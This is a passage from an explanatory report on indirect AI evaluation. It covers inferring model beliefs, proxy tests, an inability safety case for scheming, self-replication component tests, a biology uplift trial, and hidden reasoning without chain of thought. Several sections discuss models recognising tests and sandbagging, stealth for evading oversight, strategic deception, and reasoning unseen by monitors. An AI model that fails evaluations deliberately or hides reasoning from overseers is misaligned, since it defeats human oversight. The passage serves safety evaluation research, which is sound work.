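A stronger test of whether a factor is real would be to change one ability on purpose and check whether only the matching factor changes. Cai and colleagues came close to this by comparing the Yi-1.5 models with their chat versions, which had extra training in following instructions and holding conversations. The chat versions had a clearly higher estimate for instruction following, while the estimates for the other three skills hardly differed. This covers only one model family, but it is what one would expect if that factor represents instruction following.

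### Beliefs inferred from choices

The same approach can estimate hidden properties other than ability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied it to how strongly a model believes something, such as that a patient has kidney disease. They represent the belief as a number *z* between 0 and 1. When the model has to choose whether to act on the belief, for example by ordering a test, they assume that

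P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(logit *z* − logit *t*))),

where logit *z* means ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)). This is the item-response formula with belief in place of ability and a decision threshold *t* in place of difficulty. Suppose *β* = 3 and the instructions are to order a test if the chance of disease is above one in three. A model with a belief of 50% would order the test 89% of the time, and one with a belief of 20% would order it 11% of the time.

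Researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a secret role. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three about how likely an event was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then estimated the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

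For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number to the formula did not detectably improve the predictions, so one number per case seems to capture most of what the answers have in common. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Weaker models also acted on their beliefs inconsistently, often needing more confidence to act when the decision took the form of a bet, even if the payoffs were equivalent.

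A model's belief about a case depends partly on the reasoning it writes before answering, so it isn't a fixed property of the model's weights. In two models that the researchers examined more closely, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write first. To find out what a model believed at a given point, an evaluator would therefore need to collect all the answers after the same piece of reasoning.

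Smolin and Wilder claim only that assuming models have beliefs predicts their behaviour, not that models have beliefs in the philosophical sense. That could still help with lie detection, where Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most supposedly lying models held the beliefs they were lying about. If a model's decisions all pointed to one belief and its statements to another, an evaluator would have some reason to suspect a lie. But Smolin and Wilder's experiments gave the models no reason to mislead anyone. If a model made all its choices as though it held a belief it didn't, their method would recover the pretended belief.

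## Proxy tests for abilities that are too dangerous or costly to test directly

Evaluators can predict a model's score on a test from its other results only if some models have already taken that test. When a test would be too dangerous or expensive to run on any model, evaluators use a proxy test. They measure something safe or cheap to observe and treat the result as evidence about the ability they care about.

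Suppose a hospital has to judge a trainee surgeon without letting her operate. An examiner could check whether she can tell an artery from a vein, which is a prerequisite because the operation is impossible without it. The examiner could also check whether she can stitch a wound, which is a component because it is one step of the operation. Her anatomy exam mark is a correlate, because good surgeons usually have good marks but the exam isn't part of operating.

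| Proxy | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | One obstacle is out of the way | The model can't do the task |
| Component | The model can do this step | The model can't do the whole task, unless it can get around this step |
| Correlate | The ability is more likely, if the usual link holds for this model | The ability is less likely, on the same condition |

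As an example of the first row, suppose that 40 of 100 models have a prerequisite and that 10 of those 40 have the dangerous ability. If the test for the prerequisite is perfect, passing it raises the probability that a model has the ability from 10% to 25%, and failing it lowers the probability to zero. If the test wrongly fails a fifth of the models that have the prerequisite, 68 models fail and two of them have the ability, so a model that fails still has about a 3% chance of having it. Even an imperfect test of a true prerequisite can therefore be much better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it.

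### The inability argument

Developers use this logic to argue that a model is safe because it lacks something it would need to do harm. Such an argument can be the core of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was about scheming, and relied on two prerequisites. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its structure, which comes down to this:

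1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs at least basic situational awareness and also stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. The model lacks at least one of these, as its test results show.
3. So the model can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid. Under the first premise, both abilities are necessary, so the conclusion would still follow if a model gained only one of them. The second premise contains two further assumptions: that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well and that the model tried.

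Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies tests from the same safety case to a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It often scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that it still lacked the necessary skills in both areas.

That conclusion affected how the company interpreted other evidence. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in practice, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. If the company is wrong about those abilities, the deception finding is much more worrying.

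### Checking the premises

Barrett and colleagues challenged the first premise by looking for severe harm that had required no stealth. In two such cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad software change. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

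Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which sets the financial threshold at $1 billion. Both cases were also accidents, while the safety case is about a model that causes harm deliberately. But a scheming model could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake, which might take much less stealth than a top human saboteur has. The premise therefore looks too strong. Barrett and colleagues also found little support for the claim behind it, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. That support amounted to a short paragraph about how well companies have controlled their employees in the past, which the reviewers call an intuitive analogy.

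Requiring less stealth would make the first premise easier to believe but the second harder to show. Almost any secret plan takes *some* ability to avoid notice, and a model that can't match the best human saboteurs may well have enough.

To elicit Gemini 3 Pro's abilities, Google DeepMind gave it 50 attempts and used software that made it reason step by step and reflect on its work. The company tested an earlier version of the model and expected the final version to perform similarly. This was a reasonable effort, but such scores can quickly go out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published three months later, reports that the next model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were inconsistent, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold, and its stealth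 scores were similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. The company tested the newer model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation, so some of the improvement may have come from the mode rather than the model.

The company also relies on a safety buffer. It assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next round of testing will reach the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to increase some of the abilities in question, since a model that understands its situation is more useful. The researchers want a safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

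The assumption that the model tried is problematic here, because a model with good situational awareness could recognise the test and one with good stealth could fail it convincingly. A model with both prerequisites is therefore unusually able to hide them. Suppose 5% of models have both, half of these fail on purpose, and the remaining 95% fail despite trying. A failed test then lowers the probability that a model has both from 5% to only 2.6%.

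Doubts about the separate assumptions add up. If an evaluator is 90% sure that the prerequisites are necessary, 85% sure that the elicitation was good enough and 95% sure that the model tried, the evaluator can be at least 70% confident in the argument's conclusion (100 − 10 − 15 − 5), or about 73% if the doubts are independent. That may be enough for a low-risk use, but well short of what most people would want before ruling out a catastrophe.

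Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version dated 17 April), the company treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. At one of these levels, which covers stealth and situational awareness, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. Almost the same wording defined a "critical" capability level in November 2025, but the 2026 framework calls it a "tracked" level.

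Once a model reaches the tracked level, the remaining risk is assessed periodically, and the assessments can consider the model's tendencies and the quality of the defences against it. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google DeepMind will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The framework requires a safety case only at the critical levels. So once a model has both prerequisites, the company can no longer base its case on the model's inability and has to base it on the model's tendencies or the safeguards.

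### A prerequisite that can be proved

Whether scheming requires top human-level stealth is a matter of judgement, but some prerequisites are provable. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a model by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that it can't tell apart belong to the same class, and the full set of classes is called a partition. The relevant result is simple:

If two inputs are in the same class, and no reply is right for both, the model gets at least one of them wrong.

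The model's reply depends only on the class, so it gives both inputs the same reply, which can be right for at most one of them.

For example, a chess program that sees the pieces but not whose turn it is can't be competent at chess. Given the same position once with White to move and once with Black to move, it suggests the same move both times, and no move is legal for both players. An evaluator has to test both versions to detect this, because the program might do perfectly well if it were always White's turn.

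The same reasoning limits the average of a program that picks its replies at random. If the program can't detect whose turn it is, it has the same chance of giving any particular reply to both versions, so its success rates on the two can't add up to more than 100%. Over many attempts it will therefore average at most 50% on such pairs, which means that a program that averages 80% must be able to detect whose turn it is.

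The reverse doesn't follow, since a program that tracks whose turn it is may still play terribly. Mahran's extreme case is a system that copies its input word for word. Its output is different for every input, so it draws every possible distinction, but this doesn't make it competent at any task.

The same reasoning applies to a model that underperforms only on tests or misbehaves only when nobody is watching, because it must be able to tell when it is being tested or watched.

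The proof establishes the first premise of an inability argument but not the second. A model that gives the same reply to two inputs may be unable to tell them apart, or may be acting as though it can't. Mahran shows that a model that draws finer distinctions can in principle behave exactly like one that draws coarser ones, though it would also need to be able to work out how. A safety case for inability based on behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the model cooperated.

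The result also applies only to the program in its current harness. A harness that added the words "Black to move" would let the system distinguish the two versions. Real neural networks may also distinguish two inputs only partly, while a partition treats them as either distinct or identical.

### Components of self-replication

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running, is too risky to test in full on the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of the separate skills it would take, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access to it. On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate of less than 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

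AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks, and a model would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. The best models were strongest in the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model across and keep it running.

An average can conceal how much this unevenness matters. Suppose a task has four stages and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90%, 20% and 20% of the time. Its average is 55%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four in a row is

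0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, or about 3%.

Allowing three attempts at each stage would raise this to about 24%. But a failed attempt in the real world might alert somebody, which would prevent a second attempt.

The chance of completing the whole task also can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest necessary stage, which is 20% here with one attempt, so failing a component can be evidence that a model can't do the whole task. This inference fails if there is a way around the stage, and there often is. For instance, the model wouldn't need to find a computer if a person willingly ran a copy of it.

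Passing a test of each component still wouldn't prove that a model could do the whole task. The model would also have to choose the steps, put them in order, carry the results forward and recover from mistakes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on designing plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases but had trouble designing a plasmid from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

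Google DeepMind found a similar gap in hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, such as exploiting a known flaw, but none of 13 newer challenges that simulated a full attack. The company allowed between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the newer challenges also covered more types of attack, so the gap isn't due only to the difficulty of combining skills.

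These results are from 2025. Component scores are a poor guide to when a model will be able to do the whole task. If a model's success rate on each of four stages rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of completing all four rises from 13% to 66%. So when component scores improve steadily, the ability to do the whole task will probably arrive fairly suddenly.

### Written biology tests and laboratory work

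The best-studied correlate is a model's score on written tests of biological knowledge. AISI reported in 2025 that models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about fixing failed experiments. The worry is that a model with scores like these could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

Google DeepMind describes the information in its multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm, so the tests in effect check for a prerequisite. A low score would therefore be reassuring, but models now get high scores. To conclude anything from a high score, an evaluator has to treat it as a correlate of the dangerous ability. This assumes that models that know a lot of biology on paper are also a lot of help in a laboratory.

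*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the researchers had picked them for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the researchers assigned the groups.

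For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use and that isn't known to cause disease. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

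| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core sequence was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). Neither was the difference in growing cells, though it came close (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in growing cells was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

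The trial produced only nine successes in total, too few to rule out that the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with LLMs to the rate with the internet alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, the rate with LLMs could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6% and 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

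A trial would therefore miss a doubling 64% of the time. If it finds nothing 95% of the time when there is no effect, a null result divides the odds of a doubling, compared with no effect, by only about 1.5 (0.95 / 0.64).

The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in the study, which included using a pipette and measuring RNA. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants with LLMs also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with LLMs than without them. Overall, the evidence favours a modest benefit.

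Written tests had suggested a much larger advantage. AISI had found that non-experts with LLMs had 4.7 times the odds of *writing* a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence, a ratio of 2.25.

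One likely reason for the gap is that people who can answer hard questions about failed experiments have usually spent years running experiments, while a model can learn the answers from text. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of practical usefulness in a model than in a biologist, which is another example of the construct validity problem.

Hong and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Novices may also be poor at getting useful answers from the models. For example, two in five members of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes in the DNA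 task, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with the help of an LLM, and that those who used it more did better. These findings may conflict with the trial's results, or the heavier users may have been more motivated.

### What the trial implies for later models

The trial used mid-2025 models, and its results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Newer systems make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which were a major obstacle in the trial, and people are getting more practice with LLMs. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to models released since.

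The result also applies only to novices. Outside evaluators who tested Gemini 3 Pro thought it could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. A trial with biology graduates might have found a bigger effect, or a smaller one if the graduates had needed less help to begin with.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would be a proxy. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and used a harmless virus. Completing the core sequence is only part of what a real attacker would have to do, so a high success rate wouldn't have shown that the participants could carry out an attack.

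The warning about written tests probably does carry over to later models. Google DeepMind took it seriously when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, and considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial that had included Gemini 2.5 Pro. It acknowledged that those results were for an older model. To apply them to a newer model, an evaluator has to assume that the newer model isn't much more useful in the laboratory, and higher scores on written tests can't show whether it is. A single trial can't establish how much practical help increases as test scores rise.

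## Measuring reasoning that leaves no written trace

Chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the safeguards in Google DeepMind's framework, can only catch reasoning that a model writes down, so developers need to know how much a model can work out without writing it down. The written reasoning doesn't show this, because a model can leave out whatever led it to an answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers put hints into prompts. In some settings, models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

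Evaluators test for unwritten reasoning by making the model answer immediately, without writing any steps, and measuring how hard a problem it can still solve. If it correctly answers a problem that would take a person several minutes and a sheet of paper, it presumably worked out the answer internally. This inference assumes that the model had to work out the answer, which is false if it remembered the answer from training.

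### From success rates to minutes

To express the difficulty of a problem in human terms, evaluators use the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced for models that could write as much as they liked. METR's disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are horizons of this kind. The calculation is the same when the model can't write out its reasoning:

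1. Find out how long each task takes people.
2. Run the model on every task and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because of the logarithms, going from 1 minute to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

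Suppose a model answers questions of four lengths without writing anything first:

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 88% |
| 2 minutes | 70% | 73% |
| 8 minutes | 30% | 27% |
| 16 minutes | 10% | 12% |

The best fit has a *β* of about 1 and an *h* of 4 minutes, although none of the questions took people 4 minutes. The horizon means that the model would get about half of the questions right if they came from the same mix and took people 4 minutes each. It doesn't mean that the model thinks for 4 minutes, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

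### The trend since 2019

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt measured how well models do maths without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (2026), a larger study that extends his work, covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 benchmarks on maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as scheming. The researchers used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in text before they answered. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise the study in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

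GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. In separate analyses of each subject area, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

Forecasts vary widely across this interval. Starting from 3 minutes, three more years of growth would bring the horizon to about 23 minutes at the central estimate, 9 minutes at the slow end and nearly 5 hours at the fast end.

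Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged, which suggests that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. That is fairly good news for anyone who relies on monitoring, but they think 3 minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a scenario looks like a test. A model that sandbagged because of such a decision might never mention it in its chain of thought.

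These figures measure what models can work out without writing, not how much they do so in ordinary use. Some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

### Are the human times right?

Ward and colleagues had measured human times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of measured times and asked it for estimates.

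If the estimates are all too low by the same factor, the trend is unaffected. In the example above, if every question actually took people twice as long as estimated, the horizon would be 8 minutes instead of 4, but the horizons of all the other models would double too. If the factor grows with the length of the task, the trend changes. Suppose the estimates are right for 1-minute questions but put 8-minute questions at 4 minutes, and the error keeps growing at the same rate on a logarithmic scale. The true horizon would then double 1.5 times as fast, every 249 days instead of every 373.

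The researchers found a roughly similar trend when they used only questions with measured human times. They also measured difficulty without human times, using the smallest number of reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571). The agreement makes it unlikely that Claude's guesses created the trend, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 3 minutes.

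Human time also depends on the tools people have. Ward and colleagues define it as the time a person takes with a calculator, paper and pencil. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes a few seconds with a calculator and a few minutes without one, so a model's success on that problem can suggest very little internal reasoning or quite a lot, depending on which time is used.

### Remembered answers and hidden reasoning

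Memorising some answers makes a model's horizon seem longer. If the model in the example above also remembered the answers to a fifth of the questions it couldn't work out, its success rates would rise to 92%, 76%, 44% and 28%, and its horizon would rise from 4 minutes to about 6.6. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, so their headline figure is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

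Randomly generated problems largely avoid the problem of memorised answers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model is unlikely to have memorised more than a few of their products. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) gave 13 models 1,000 such multiplications and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested steps, in a format that follows Greenblatt's.

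Some models reasoned in writing despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those answers, but models are more likely to do this on hard problems, so the remaining problems were easier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67% on nested arithmetic after the researchers discarded 61% of its answers. When they prevented the written reasoning by writing the start of the answer for it, its score fell to between 57% and 58%. Three of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, don't allow this, so their scores may be too high.

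A provider's system could also do hidden reasoning before it returns an answer. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off through a setting on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, but they couldn't control how each provider ran its models. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, scored 99.3% on multiplication problems through OpenRouter but 90.6% on the same problems when the researchers ran it themselves.

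GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% on the nested arithmetic and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%. GPT-5.5 may just be much better at arithmetic, but discarded answers or hidden reasoning could also have raised its score, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. Its 3-minute horizon is uncertain for the same reason. The trend across models is less affected, since Ward and colleagues found roughly the same doubling time whichever single model they left out. Evaluators can rule out hidden reasoning by running a model themselves, which requires its weights.

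### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A model that has to answer at once may also perform below its ability, so its score without a chain of thought can have its own elicitation gap. One way to narrow the gap is to put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model extra passes through its layers before it answers.

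*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the chain of thought with filler dots to test why writing one helps. If the dots had also helped, the benefit might have come from the extra computation rather than from the written steps. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common benchmarks, although small models could learn to use it on certain tasks.

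Greenblatt found that newer models benefit from filler without any special training, and that repeating the question can help too. Brauer and colleagues report his finding that 300 counting tokens before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Several other models gained little or nothing.

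The choice of filler can greatly affect a model's score. Using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

Brauer and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal activity they could examine. These are DeepSeek V3's results:

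| Task | Example | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add them | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% | 24% |
| Recall a name and find a letter in it | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Each value depends on the one before | 31% | 61% |

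They then used a technique called the logit lens to translate the internal activity at each filler token into the word or number it most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numerical facts and add them, the first number appeared at early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

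To check that the model used this activity, Brauer and colleagues took the stored keys and values of the filler tokens from one question and inserted them into another. When the task was to add a number to one fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Using another model to interpret the readings, they recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. Researchers can therefore read unwritten reasoning from a model's internal activity, at least on tasks with steps this clear.

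But filler tokens can raise a model's score even when the model can't use them to work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from receiving any information about multiplication problems, Qwen3-235B still scored 60.7%, compared with 60.9% with normal filler and 57.3% with none. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing which parts of the prompt the model attended to.

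### Combining facts the model already knows

To answer a two-hop question such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother's name. Researchers first check that the model knows each fact separately, so that they can attribute a wrong answer to a failure to combine the facts rather than to not knowing them.

Models have been surprisingly bad at this without a chain of thought. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in combining known facts 92.8% of the time when it could write out its reasoning, but only 7.6% of the time when it couldn't. The test excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as connecting the song directly with the mother's name. Tests that allowed shortcuts gave scores about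 three times as high on average, so they can greatly overstate this kind of reasoning.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter check, in which researchers fine-tuned four models on invented facts, so the models couldn't have memorised answers that required combining them. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine the facts in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. However, facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be harder to combine than facts a model has met many times in its original training.

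Models may fail to combine two facts they know because the first becomes available too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often find the linking name but their later layers fail to use it. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied activity from a late layer back into an earlier one, giving the model a second chance to look up the next fact. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

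These failures are a problem for the time horizon. A person who knows three facts can probably combine them in a few seconds, yet Gemini 3 Pro managed it only 18% of the time without filler. Claude Opus 4.5 had similar trouble when Baherwani and colleagues told it to answer "N/A" whenever a product was odd. A person can check this at a glance, because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. The model followed the rule for 33.5% of the odd products, or 44.5% with filler, while it got most of the multiplications right. (The worked examples in the prompt may have encouraged it to give a number.)

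A single horizon averages over such differences, so it depends on the mix of questions in the test. More fact-combining questions would probably shorten it, and more multiplication might lengthen it. To learn whether a model could plan a particular kind of sabotage without writing out its reasoning, evaluators should therefore test it on problems with a similar structure rather than rely on the average.

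### A limit set by the architecture

All of these tests give only a lower bound on what a model can work out internally. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose an upper bound, which they calculate from the model's design alone.

In a standard transformer, information moves from the first layer to the last and can return to the first only through a token the model writes. The model can therefore perform only a limited number of steps in sequence between tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of steps that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as written text.

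Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the computation into simple operations that take at most two numbers each, then count the steps, treating operations that can happen at the same time as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps. Counting layers would be a cruder measure, because one layer can contain more steps than another.

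For a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the calculation is:

- First hidden layer: one multiplication and one activation function, 2 steps.
- Second hidden layer: one multiplication, two steps to add four numbers and one activation function, 4 steps.
- Output: one multiplication and two steps of addition, 3 steps.

The total is 9. The same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. These are upper bounds because somebody might find a shorter way to compute the same result.

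For a standard transformer with *L* layers, an internal width of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

rounding each logarithm up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds only 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

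This also explains the limits of filler tokens. A hundred dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but the model can't send a result from its last layer back to its first through a dot that is the same for every question. Filler therefore barely changes the number of steps the model can do in sequence, and it should help more with problems that split into parallel parts than with long chains of dependent steps.

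Some newer designs remove the limit by feeding the model's final internal state back in as the next input, instead of a written token. Such a model can continue for as many rounds as its developer allows. A thousand rounds would raise the depth in the example from 4,920 to nearly 5 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models that write out their chain of thought.

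The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text over many rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can interpret what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't. Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with a rule based on training. Text counts as interpretable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating human material and developers haven't since given the tokens a different kind of content. With this rule, researchers can calculate the depth before training begins. But text that later training turns into gibberish still counts as interpretable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the chain of thought.

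Depth and the time horizon measure different things, and nobody has a way to convert steps into minutes. Depth limits how many internal steps a model can take in sequence, but not how much it does in parallel or how much it remembers, and it doesn't show how well the model uses the steps it has. Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, while the time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled about every year. If closed models follow the same pattern, most of the improvement has come from using a similar depth better or from knowing more, and tracking only depth would have missed it. The horizon can't be measured until a model exists, so tracking it alone would give no advance warning of a new design.

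Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a closed model, because they don't know how many layers it has or how wide it is. For GPT-6 Astra, they have only a statement from OpenAI's chief scientist that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models that came just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

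## Estimating the undisclosed size of a model

Companies that keep a model's depth secret usually keep its parameter count secret too. Parameters are the model's weights, and a model's size normally means the number of them. Outsiders want to know the size because it largely determines what a model costs to run. Without it, they also can't tell whether a new model beats an old one because of better training or because it is bigger.

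Size is a good test case for indirect measurement because estimates can be checked against the known parameter counts of open-weight models. A researcher can test a method on dozens of open models before applying it to closed ones. No such check is available for the score a model would have reached with full effort.

### Why facts take up space

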